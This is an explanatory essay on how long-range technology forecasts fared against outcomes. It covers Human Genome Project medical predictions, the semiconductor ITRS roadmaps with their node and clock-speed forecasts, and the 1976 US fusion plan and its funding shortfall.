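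Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment", because the short reads are useful only alongside the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project paid for. Longer reads, which can be used to assemble a genome from scratch, still cost more. NIH had asked for both kinds of sequencing in 2004, and the easier kind met the price.

NHGRI's cost data end in May 2022, at about $540 a genome, and the institute has published no figure for 2025 or 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will maintain a single cost curve again, since different machines now produce different kinds of genome sequence. In *Sequencing and the Human Genome Project*, the manufacturer MGI advertises a genome for under $100, but an advertised price is not comparable with NHGRI's cost data.

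### A patient in 2010

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), a lecture to Massachusetts doctors in May 1999, described a hypothetical medical appointment in 2010. The patient, John, is 23, smokes, and has high cholesterol and a family history of heart attacks. He takes 15 genetic tests from a cheek swab. A week later he learns that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, 4 times the usual risk of colon cancer and 6 times the usual risk of lung cancer, but less than half the usual risk of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Drugs matched to his genes bring his heart risk back to normal, and the news about lung cancer persuades him to stop smoking.

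Collins called the case hypothetical and made up some of the genes in John's results, but he gave it a specific year and kept making similar forecasts. In 2000 he listed six predictions for 2010. Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, expected genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so".

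Collins, who was director of NIH by April 2010, reprinted his list from 2000 in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins 2010) and judged that all six predictions had come true, with some caveats. The table shows four of the predictions beside two forecasts from the 1999 lecture.

| Forecast for 2010 | Made | Result by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show large differences in a person's risk of several common diseases | 1999 | Mostly failed: known variants explained little of the inherited risk |
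| Doctors choose preventive drugs by a patient's genes | 1999 | Partly met: tests predicted response to just over a dozen drugs |
| Predictive tests are available for a dozen conditions | 2000 | Met, but many of the predictions were of little clinical use |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2000 | Collins counted it as met; most people's care had not changed |
| The US bans genetic discrimination | 2000 | Met in 2008 for health insurance and jobs |
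| Access to genetic medicine stays unequal | 2000 | Met |

Collins's verdict on his own list is fair to its wording, but the list requires only that tests be available, whereas John needs tests that work. The prediction about unequal access would probably have come true without any medical progress. In the same article, Collins conceded that the genome project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Critics were harsher. Twenty years after the lecture, Joyner and Paneth (2019) concluded in *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* that its predictions had failed.

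### Why medicine was harder to schedule

John's test results attribute each disease to two or three genes at most, or just one for lung cancer. In 1999 nobody knew how many genes contribute to common diseases. Collins put the total number of human genes at 80,000, about four times the true figure. Researchers began running genome-wide association studies to find the genes involved in these diseases. These studies test hundreds of thousands of common variants in patients and healthy people to find any that are more frequent in the patients. They found a great many variants, most with small effects.

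Small effects are a problem partly because they are hard to detect. Suppose half of healthy people carry some variant. If it triples the odds of a disease, a study needs about 300 patients and 300 healthy people to have an 80 percent chance of finding it, at the strict threshold required when testing a million variants at once. If it raises the odds by 10 percent, the study needs about 35,000 of each. Even then, John could learn almost nothing worth acting on from that variant alone.

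Collins had anticipated this difficulty. In 1999 he told the doctors that working out the genetics of common diseases was "a formidable task", and that weak variants together account for more illness than the strong ones researchers could already find. He then described a hypothetical patient in 2010, assuming that researchers would have solved the problem by then.

Knowing the gene was often not enough either. Collins's example was hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up and damages the organs. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, a single mutation causes most cases, and doctors can treat it by removing blood, all of which favour screening. Collins still thought screening should wait for more research, because some people with the mutation never become ill and the test could not show who would.

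A patient like John also depends on people outside the control of any sequencing programme. Somebody has to run trials that show the test improves health, doctors have to learn to use the results, and insurers have to pay. Collins noted that most primary care doctors had never had an hour of formal training in genetics.

The cost of sequencing a genome had none of these difficulties, because it was a single number that NHGRI defined, the centres reported regularly, and better machines lowered directly. But it was only a proxy for medical progress, and it could fall without medicine improving. Collins reported that sequencing costs fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and in the same article called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest".

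### Benefits that came elsewhere

Defenders of genomic medicine reply, with good reason, that the benefits were real but came later and outside the common diseases in John's results. By 2010, doctors could test whether some women with breast cancer needed chemotherapy, and several cancer drugs targeted specific genetic faults. *A genome story*, Collins's tenth-anniversary commentary, describes a cancer patient whose doctors matched a drug to her tumour's genetic profile. About three-quarters of patients with similar profiles responded well.

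Some standard examples of genomic medicine owe less to the genome project than they seem to. Collins's 2010 list of successful drugs included trastuzumab and imatinib, but US regulators approved them in 1998 and 2001, and biologists had identified the relevant genes in the 1980s.

Cheap sequencing helped most with diseases that have simple genetic causes. Many rare diseases come from a fault in one gene, and many tumours depend on a few powerful mutations, so both avoid the problem of small genetic effects that made the forecasts for heart disease and diabetes fail. Collins estimated that finding the cystic fibrosis gene, which took his and other laboratories years and succeeded in 1989, had cost $50 million. By 2010 a good graduate student could do the equivalent in a few days.

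The predicted dates were still missed, and the later forecasts were harder to prove wrong. In 2000, Collins thought a complete transformation in medicine might take another 15 or 20 years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*. On the tenth anniversary, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes".

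### Predictions for 2030

In October 2020, NHGRI published ten "bold predictions" for 2030 in *Strategic vision for improving human health at The Forefront of Genomics*. It warned that most were "unlikely to be fully attained" and said it meant them to inspire people. They are therefore not forecasts, and most are not targets that anyone has a budget to meet. Gunter and Green, writing from NHGRI, called them "provocatively audacious" in *To boldly go* (2023).

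One prediction is that any research laboratory will be able to produce and analyse a complete human genome as easily as it purifies DNA. Ordinary re-sequencing is already cheap enough to be this routine, but it does not produce a complete genome. Researchers first achieved that in 2022, and it still requires more expensive long reads.

Another prediction is that "variants of uncertain significance" will be obsolete. These are differences in a patient's DNA that a laboratory cannot classify as harmful or harmless. Researchers now make thousands of versions of a gene, each with a different change, and test in cells which ones still work. Doug Fowler, who works on these methods, and Heidi Rehm are two of the prediction's most optimistic supporters, but even they expect it to fall short. In *Will variants of uncertain significance still exist in 2030?* (2024), they argue that many, and perhaps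 most, of the uncertain variants in coding regions will be resolved by 2030. That would be a large achievement, but the prediction covers all variants, and coding regions make up less than 2 percent of the genome.

NHGRI has also changed the wording of some predictions. In 2020 it predicted that people of diverse ancestry would "benefit equitably" from genomics by 2030. On its website, it now predicts only that people from diverse populations "will all benefit", which is much easier to achieve. NHGRI attributes the changes on its site to a 2025 revision that aligned the strategy with the US administration's priorities. As with any project whose targets have been revised, it will be fairest to judge the results in 2030 against the original text.

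## The semiconductor roadmaps, 1992 to today

Chipmakers and their suppliers rewrote their shared roadmap every year or two for more than two decades, and in the early editions they mostly moved dates earlier. Engineers shrank the features on chips faster than the first roadmap required. But several of the roadmap's forecasts for processor speeds, silicon wafer sizes and the arrival of new manufacturing machines were badly wrong.

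### Moore's law

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds many transistors, or electrical switches, and the wires between them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. The most complex chips of 1975 came close. That year Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years from about 1980.

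Both forecasts are called Moore's law, and the industry's planners used the name for different rates at different times. In 1994 they meant four times as many components every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. By 2009 they meant a doubling about every 24 months. Over 15 years the faster rate multiplies the number of components by 1,024 and the slower one by 181, so the industry could keep up with the slower rate while falling far behind the faster one.

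### Why chipmakers wanted a shared plan

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese companies. Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, describe the response in *International Technology Roadmaps*. SEMATECH planned its work at workshops in 1987 and 1988, aiming to make features 0.35 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide by 1993. It met that goal. The planners had considered printing the features with X-rays, but the industry eventually managed with ordinary ultraviolet light.

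Congress also set up an advisory committee, whose first report was titled *A Strategic Industry at Risk*. In 1991 the committee held a workshop on whether US companies could reach 0.12 µm by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Participants generally thought the technology could move that fast, but companies doubted it would pay. The committee was about to dissolve, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) to continue the work. Moore chaired the SIA's technology committee, which decided to plan 15 years ahead.

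Chipmakers also had a practical reason to agree on dates. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and chemicals from many companies, and most of these are useless until the others are ready. Suppliers have to deliver trial versions of their machines two to three years before production starts. A supplier that prepares for the wrong feature size or the wrong year may never earn back its investment.

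### How the roadmaps worked

The SIA held its workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. About 200 people from industry, universities and government met for three days in 11 working groups. One group covered lithography (printing patterns onto silicon with light), and others covered wiring, materials and factories. The groups had circulated drafts beforehand, and they alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed.

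The roadmap's tables ran 15 years ahead, with a column for every third year. The roadmap also gave each stage of manufacturing a share of the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, with 35 percent going to lithography. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the whole exercise cost about $1 million a year, which is very little for an industry whose sales they expected to exceed $135 billion in 1995.

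The SIA published new editions in 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined it to form the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which published a roadmap of the same name. The group issued a full edition in odd-numbered years and corrected the tables in even-numbered years. The 2001 edition was the work of 839 volunteers, 445 of them from chipmakers and 185 from their suppliers.

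A central committee set the main targets first, and the working groups then determined what their own areas would need to meet them. According to the ITRS, this was partly to offset the groups' tendency to be conservative. The committee wanted the cost per transistor to keep falling at the historical rate of about 29 percent a year, whether or not engineers already knew how to achieve that. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), the main set of tables in the 2000 update, follows the most aggressive of three scenarios that the committee was still debating.

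Colours in the tables showed how close manufacturers were to a solution. White meant that they had one and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. Engineers called the place where the red cells began the "red brick wall". In 1999 ITRS projected that the industry might hit the wall in 2005, at features of 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). In 2001 it moved the date to 2003 because progress had been faster than expected, but the industry still got past 100 nm.

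A red cell could mean that ITRS expected the industry to reach the value, perhaps late, or never to reach it. Readers often ignored the colours and treated every number as certain, which ITRS called a serious mistake. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) describes itself as less a forecast than a way to show where research is needed, and says that taking part committed no company to meeting the targets. The later columns are therefore closer to targets than to forecasts.

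### The 1992 table

The first roadmap covered 1992 to 2007. Its forecast for feature size was too cautious, while other forecasts were far too optimistic.

| | 1992 | Forecast for 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 0.5 µm | 0.10 µm | 0.09 µm in 2004 |
| Capacity of a memory chip | 16 megabits | 16 gigabits | 16 gigabits around 2018 |
| Area of a processor | 250 mm² | 1,250 mm² | 143 mm² (Intel Core 2 Duo, 2006) |
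| Wafer diameter | 200 mm | 200–400 mm | 300 mm |

The memory forecast shows where the planners went wrong. They assumed that memory chip capacity would keep growing fourfold every three years, or about 1,000-fold by 2007. Shrinking features from 0.5 to 0.10 µm makes each component 25 times smaller in area, so they needed another factor of 41. They expected chip area to grow from 132 to 1,000 mm², a factor of 7.6. The remaining factor of about 5.4 had to come from more compact designs.

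Memory buyers would not pay for such large chips, so chipmakers kept them small and capacity grew more slowly. If we take 2018 as the year 16-gigabit chips arrived, the slip ratio is 26 ÷ 15 = 1.7, although the features themselves arrived early.

A processor of 1,250 mm² would also have been hard to print. The best lithography machines of 2001 could expose 800 mm² at a time, and ITRS expected the affordable area to shrink to 572 mm². The 2001 edition kept the target for mainstream processors at 140 mm² for every year up to 2016, and forecast that such a processor would have 307 million transistors in 2006. The Core 2 Duo, which Intel released that year, had 291 million on 143 mm². This was an excellent forecast for five years ahead. The 1992 planners had got the same row wrong by a factor of almost nine.

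### Features shrank ahead of schedule

ITRS called each generation of chips a technology node and dated it by the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from the centre of one metal line to the centre of the next. Features at each node were about 0.7 times the size of those at the last, so they halved in size every two nodes, and each node fitted about twice as many components on the same area. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps allowed three years per node, a reduction in feature size of about 11 percent a year. During the 1998 and 1999 revisions, ITRS found that chipmakers had moved ahead of this schedule and were taking about two years per node, a reduction of about 16 percent a year.

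The 1992 roadmap scheduled 0.18 µm for 2001. According to the 2001 edition, chipmakers reached it in 1999, taking 7 years instead of 9, a slip ratio of 0.78. The 1994 roadmap scheduled 0.13 µm for 2004. Chipmakers reached it in 2001, taking 7 years instead of 10, a ratio of 0.7. Later surveys reported in the 2009 ITRS suggest that chipmakers reached both nodes about a year later than these dates, which would still be ahead of schedule, with ratios of 0.89 and 0.8.

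The 1991 workshop's ambitious plan was to reach 0.12 µm by 2000, and the more cautious consensus that replaced it set the date at 2004. Chipmakers reached that size around 2002, about two years ahead of the consensus date and two years behind the workshop's, a slip ratio of about 1.2 for the workshop's plan.

The ITRS at first treated the faster pace as temporary. In 1999 it brought 0.18 µm forward by a year and assumed that three-year steps would then resume, but a year later it had to bring 0.13 µm forward as well. In 2001 it again expected three-year steps, which proved roughly right for memory. It placed 45 nm in 2010, and it still gave that date in 2009.

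New kinds of transistor fell further behind schedule than smaller features did. The 2001 ITRS estimated that factories might be using transistors with more than one gate (the part that switches the current on and off), such as the FinFET, by about 2007. Intel announced production in 2011, a slip ratio of 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7. By then ITRS had moved the date to 2015, so the 2011 edition describes the same event as an acceleration of four years, and a reader who had only that edition would count a late result as early.

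### Clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The table compares the ITRS forecasts with the fastest desktop processors Intel sold at the time. From 2014 on, the Intel figures are the highest speed a single core could reach for short periods.

| Edition | Forecast | Intel's fastest |
|---|---|---|
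| 1999 | 3.5 GHz in 2005 | 3.8 GHz |
| 1999 | 13.5 GHz in 2014 | 4.4 GHz |
| 2001 | 5.2 GHz in 2005 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2001 | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | 4.4 GHz |
| 2009 | 9.9 GHz in 2017 | 4.7 GHz |
| 2011 | 4.7 GHz in 2017 | 4.7 GHz |

The 1999 forecast for 2005 was slightly too low. Two years later ITRS raised it by almost half, shortly before speeds stopped rising.

The limit was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. In its 2001 edition ITRS had the clock speed rising 17-fold by 2016 while the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If the capacitance stays the same, power then rises by a factor of

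17 × (0.4 ÷ 1.1)² = 2.2,

which matches the increase that ITRS allowed for, from 130 to 288 watts. The forecast for clock speed therefore depended on the forecast for voltage. But at very low voltages, transistors either switch slowly or leak a lot of current when they are supposed to be off, and in practice the voltage stayed near 1 volt. At that voltage, the same increase in speed would have needed about 1,800 watts, more than an electric heater. Chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip instead.

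The roadmap was slow to reflect this. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, yet five years later the roadmap's tables still forecast that speeds would grow by 8 percent a year. In ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), the design group cut the growth rate to 4 percent and lowered the starting point, which halved the forecast for 2017. The new forecasts were good. The one for 2024 was 6.2 GHz, and Intel released a 6.2 GHz processor that year. In 2001, the roadmap had forecast 6.7 GHz for 2007, so the slip ratio for that milestone is at least 23 ÷ 6 = 3.8.

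### 450 mm wafers

A larger wafer holds more chips, and many manufacturing steps cost about the same for a large wafer as for a small one. In 1992 the planners allowed for wafers of up to 400 mm from 1998. Two years later they settled on 300 mm, and factories began using that size in volume around 2001. The next planned size was 450 mm, which has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer.

ITRS's dates for 450 mm production slipped slowly:

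- in 2001, it was due in 2013
- in 2009, between 2014 and 2016
- in 2011, in 2015 or 2016

Using the midpoint of each range, the expected wait for 450 mm wafers fell from 12 years in 2001 to 6 in 2009 and 4.5 in 2011. The drift rate was −0.75 in both periods, which suggested that the project would finish only a few years late. In 2011 Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries announced they would invest $4.4 billion in 450 mm and other manufacturing technology. The 450 mm consortium wound down around the end of 2016, and nobody has built a 450 mm production line.

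The 2009 edition's warnings were better than its dates. One working group pointed out that 300 mm wafers had taken about seven years to get from development to production. Wafer suppliers expected to start developing 450 mm wafers by 2011, which implied production in 2018. The central committee reported this estimate but kept its own range of dates.

ITRS also acknowledged in 2009 that it was not known when the main equipment suppliers planned to build prototypes. Those suppliers had good reason to hesitate. Large 300 mm factories already cost $4 billion or more, and 450 mm factories would cost more, so few companies could buy the new machines. The suppliers would also have had to pay for much of the development, while chipmakers would have received most of the savings.

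### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The size of the smallest features a lithography machine can print depends partly on the wavelength of its light. By the early 2000s the most advanced machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light. In 1997 Intel and other companies founded a consortium to develop EUV, and chipmakers at first hoped to use it in production during the 2000s.

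Making enough of this light was extremely difficult. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so after 11 reflections about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02).

The source therefore has to be very bright. In the design that eventually worked, a generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. A factory needs about 250 watts of this light to print about 125 wafers an hour. Around 2011 the sources produced about 10 watts, enough for perhaps five wafers an hour.

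ITRS's lithography group nevertheless expected EUV production to begin in 2013 for memory and in 2015 for processors. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, demonstrated a 250-watt light source in 2017. Samsung began producing processors with EUV in 2018, and TSMC in 2019. If we take 2019 as the start of volume production, the slip ratio for processors from the 2011 edition is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. Samsung first shipped ordinary memory made with EUV in 2020, nine years after the 2011 edition instead of the planned two, a ratio of 4.5. Makers of flash memory, the kind that keeps data without power, did not need EUV because they began stacking cells instead of shrinking them.

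Chipmakers kept shrinking features despite the delay. They continued to use 193 nm light and printed the finest layers in several passes, each with its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern). This was expensive. In one model in the 2011 edition, the number of masks for a processor peaks at 65 if EUV arrives in 2015 and at nearly 80 if it arrives in 2017.

### Did the roadmap fulfil itself?

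Many people in the industry thought that Moore's law held because everyone planned for it. The 2009 edition of ITRS called this "a valid view" to a certain extent, because companies compared themselves with the roadmap and it had been effective in directing research. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap to set funding priorities, and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around it.

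The trend was much older than the roadmap, though. By the mid-1990s, the cost of a component had been falling by up to 30 percent a year for nearly three decades. Many experts doubted in 1994 that the pace could continue, but the committee based the roadmap on the assumption that it would, because nobody could agree on how it would slow. Other technologies have had similarly steady falls in cost without a shared roadmap.

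The ITRS itself often attributed the pace to demand. Customers expected twice as many transistors for the same price every two years, which means the price per transistor falls by 29 percent a year (1 − 1/√2). Even without a roadmap, a chipmaker that fell behind would lose sales to competitors that kept up.

In the late 1990s, chipmakers reached nodes a year or more before the dates in the roadmap's tables, so the roadmap did not simply fulfil itself. It could still have influenced their pace, because ITRS observed that companies treated its dates as something to beat. Companies may have used the published dates to judge how fast their competitors were likely to be, and all moved faster as a result.

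The 450 mm wafer is better evidence against the strong version of the claim. It was in the roadmap's tables for a decade and several of the largest chipmakers supported it, but it still failed because suppliers had little to gain. Heat also kept clock speeds below the forecasts. The roadmap probably helped companies keep up a pace they already had reasons to want, mainly by showing suppliers what to prepare and when. It's hard to say how much slower the industry would have been without it, since there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

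### More researchers for the same pace

Keeping the pace took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) roughly estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year.

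The exact multiple is uncertain, because companies do not report how they divide their research between shrinking transistors and designing products. Even a much smaller multiple would mean that the steady trend on the chart depended on rapid growth in effort. Rising sales paid for this growth. The roadmap's dates therefore depended on money, like those of the 1976 fusion plan, although this condition does not appear in the roadmap's tables. A company that had kept its research budget fixed would have fallen behind within a few years.

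### How node names lost their meaning

In the 1990s, a node's name roughly matched the size of some feature on the chip, though not every feature. In 2001, processors at the 130 nm node had gates only 65 nm long, because chipmakers had shortened the gates faster than they had moved the wires closer together.

Different kinds of chip then began to shrink at different rates. The ITRS had stopped using the word "node" by its 2009 edition, because a single number had become misleading and companies were announcing "node acceleration" without defining it. Chipmakers kept the node names and continued to multiply the number in them by about 0.7 each generation, which they could do regardless of the chips' actual measurements.

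In 2020 the metal lines on leading processors were 36 nm apart at their closest. The old definition used half that distance, which would make this an 18 nm generation, but chipmakers were selling "7 nm" and "5 nm" processors. The new names partly reflected other ways engineers had found to fit more transistors into the same area, such as more compact circuit layouts. But the name had become a proxy measure that a company could improve without making anything smaller.

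The measured pitch also shows a delay that isn't visible in the node names. The 2011 ITRS projected that processors would reach a half-pitch of 18 nm between 2016 and 2017. If they reached it in 2020, it took about 9 years instead of 5.5, a slip ratio of about 1.6. Even so, the industry was slightly ahead of the first roadmap. If we extend the 1992 table beyond 2007 at its planned rate, 18 nm would have been due in 2022 or 2023. Chipmakers gained several years on the 1992 schedule by the early 2000s and lost most of them in the 2010s.

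### After the international roadmap

The last edition of the ITRS, published in 2016, predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021 and that chipmakers would stack them in layers instead. By 2016 the industry had less use for a shared plan. Only four companies still made leading-edge processors and similar chips, down from more than twenty around 2001. They could negotiate directly with their few suppliers, and they had more to lose by telling competitors their plans. The goal was also less clear, since smaller features no longer brought higher speeds, and phones and data centres needed different improvements.

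IEEE took over the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which starts from what whole systems need. Its tables still look about 15 years ahead. The 2021 update expected a generation labeled "2.1 nm" in 2025, with metal lines 20 nm apart, center to center. The half-pitch would be 10 nm, almost five times the number in the label.

The dates that individual companies announce are now the main guide to when the next chips will arrive, and companies vary in how well they meet them. In 2022 TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said that production of its "2 nm" generation would start in 2025. It started in the last quarter of 2025, so the slip ratio is about 1. In 2025 TSMC set 2028 as the date for A14, the generation after next.

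Intel has done worse. It planned to start making its "10 nm" chips around 2016 but did not produce them in volume until 2019. In July 2021 it published a plan for five generations in four years. It dropped the fourth, 20A, from its products in 2024. The fifth, 18A, was due in early 2025 and went into volume production late that year, a slip ratio of about 1.2. In 2022 Samsung planned to make "1.4 nm" chips in 2027, but by 2025 it had moved the date to 2029.

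## The 1976 United States plan for fusion power

Unlike the semiconductor roadmaps, the 1976 fusion plan included research budgets. ERDA, the US agency that then ran energy research, estimated the money needed each year to meet each of its target dates for fusion power. Its reference path scheduled a demonstration reactor for 1998. Congress provided less than a third of the money for that path and nobody built the reactor, so people in the field often say that fusion is late only because governments didn't pay for it. Funding explains a lot of the delay, but probably not all of it.

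### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei into heavier ones. Nuclei repel each other because they all carry positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to about 100 million degrees. At that temperature, atoms separate into nuclei and electrons, forming a gas called a plasma. The plasma cools at once if it touches a solid wall, but its charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a strong field can keep most of it away from the wall.

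The plasma also has to be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and it has to hold its heat long enough for fusion to replace what leaks out. The energy confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. For the easiest fuel, a plasma can keep itself hot once density × temperature × confinement time reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵. Here the density is in nuclei per cubic centimetre, the time is in seconds, and the temperature is in kiloelectronvolts, each worth about 11.6 million degrees. Suppose a plasma is at 15 kiloelectronvolts, or about 170 million degrees, and has 10¹⁴ nuclei per cubic centimetre, about 1/250,000 as many particles as air. It then needs a confinement time of

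3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 15) = 2 seconds.

Fusion gain, or *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the external power that heats the plasma. *Q* = 1 is called break-even. A power plant needs a much higher *Q* because it loses much of its energy in making electricity and has to run its own heating systems. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) puts the requirement at more than 10.

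The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. ERDA's planners noted that every other fuel needs at least ten times the product of density and confinement time, and at least five times the temperature. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the magnetic field and heats the plasma. At *Q* = 5, this self-heating equals the heating from outside, and at ignition the plasma needs no outside heating.

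The other four-fifths of the energy goes to a neutron, which escapes. Neutrons damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Tritium is also radioactive, and there is almost none in nature, so a power plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Experiments, unlike power plants, can avoid most of these problems by running on deuterium alone.

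### Early optimism

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. American, British and Soviet scientists were already working on it in secret. In January 1958 the British announced that neutrons from their ZETA machine probably came from a plasma hot enough for fusion, but they withdrew the claim in May. All three countries made their research public later that year, having found plasma much harder to hold than they had hoped.

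According to *Fusion* (Post, 1971), in the simplest magnetic bottles the whole plasma slid to the wall within microseconds. Physicists fixed this by reshaping the magnetic fields, but turbulence still let the plasma escape within milliseconds. By the early 1960s, the optimism of the 1950s had given way to serious doubts that magnetic confinement could ever produce net energy, according to *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990).

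Soviet physicists revived the field in the late 1960s with the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnetic fields from coils and from a current in the plasma itself. One of their tokamaks held a plasma at 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds. In 1971 Post, who worked on a rival design in California, made predictions that he called "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". He forecast that the first applications of fusion power could come in the 1980s if the next five years of experiments went well and budgets grew.

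### Five funding paths

ERDA's planners wrote the plan during the energy crisis, when fusion budgets were rising quickly. They called its five paths Logic I to Logic V.

| Path | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
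| Logic III | Aggressive (the reference path) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower program would have lowered peak annual spending but not the total cost. Logic II costs more overall than Logic IV because the government would have had to run the laboratories for 12 more years, but its annual spending peaks at $855 million, compared with $1,041 million for Logic III and $1,329 million for Logic IV. DOE, ERDA's successor, reached a similar result in 1979, estimating that a plant in 1995 would cost $12.1 billion and one in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion. Rowberg thinks the high annual budgets were the main reason neither agency chose a faster pace.

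On the reference path, five machines would come into operation in turn:

- in 1981, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium
- in 1985, a machine to test ignition or serve as a prototype for a power reactor
- in 1988, an engineering test reactor for materials and components
- in 1991, an experimental power reactor that would produce net electricity
- in 1998, the demonstration reactor, or DEMO

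This schedule left very little time to learn from one machine before starting the next. Work on the ignition machine was to start in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run. Work on the experimental power reactor would start the year the ignition machine was finished, and work on DEMO the year the experimental reactor was finished.

The planners knew that the physics results might be poor. They scheduled an assessment of tokamaks for 1979 and worked out how different results would change the date of DEMO. With the same Logic III strategy, DEMO would come in 1995 on their optimistic assumptions and in 2005 on their pessimistic ones. If the results were poor enough, the plan set no date for DEMO and scheduled only a reassessment in 1982. So even with ample funding, the planners allowed for a range of at least ten years.

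### What the machines achieved

TFTR, at Princeton, produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late, a slip ratio of 1.3. The Joint European Torus (JET), a larger tokamak in England, followed in 1983. For years both ran almost entirely on deuterium, and physicists calculated how much power the same plasma would have produced with tritium. Baldwin and colleagues report that TFTR reached an "equivalent" gain of about 0.5 in 1988 and JET reached about 0.8 soon afterwards.

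The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, which advised the US energy secretary, calculated in its *Final Report* (1990) that the product of density, temperature and confinement time had risen 10,000-fold in 15 years, and that another sevenfold increase would be enough for ignition. TFTR had reached 300 million degrees, hotter than a power plant needs. JET had reached the temperature, density and confinement time of a reactor, though not all in the same plasma.

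TFTR began its main tritium experiments in December 1993. Its best run, in November 1994, produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of just under 0.3. This was at the bottom of the advisory committee's projected range of 10 to 30 megawatts. JET produced 16 megawatts in 1997, with a gain of about 0.6. Neither machine reached break-even, which a House committee had expected TFTR to demonstrate.

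Both records lasted only a moment, whereas a power plant has to run for months. JET later produced less power for longer. It released 59 megajoules over about five seconds in 2021 and 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat) in 2023, shortly before it closed.

TFTR closed in 1997. The United States never built any of the machines that were supposed to follow it.

### What Congress paid

Rowberg lists the fusion budget for every year from 1951 to 2000, adjusted for inflation. The table converts his figures to 1978 dollars, the unit ERDA used.

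| Fiscal year | Actual | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $325 million | $303 million | $410 million |
| 1982 | $322 million | $403 million | $755 million |
| 1986 | $231 million | $506 million | $794 million |
| 1990 | $173 million | $613 million | $746 million |
| 1995 | $168 million | $600 million | $1,041 million |
| 1998 | $99 million | $683 million | $654 million |

Between 1978 and 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which was 29 percent of the cost of Logic III and 41 percent of what Logic II required by 1998. Baldwin and colleagues wrote that funding never reached even the lowest level that would lead to a reactor. This slightly overstates the shortfall, because Congress provided a little more than the Logic II amount in 1978 and 1979 before providing less than that amount every year from 1980 onwards.

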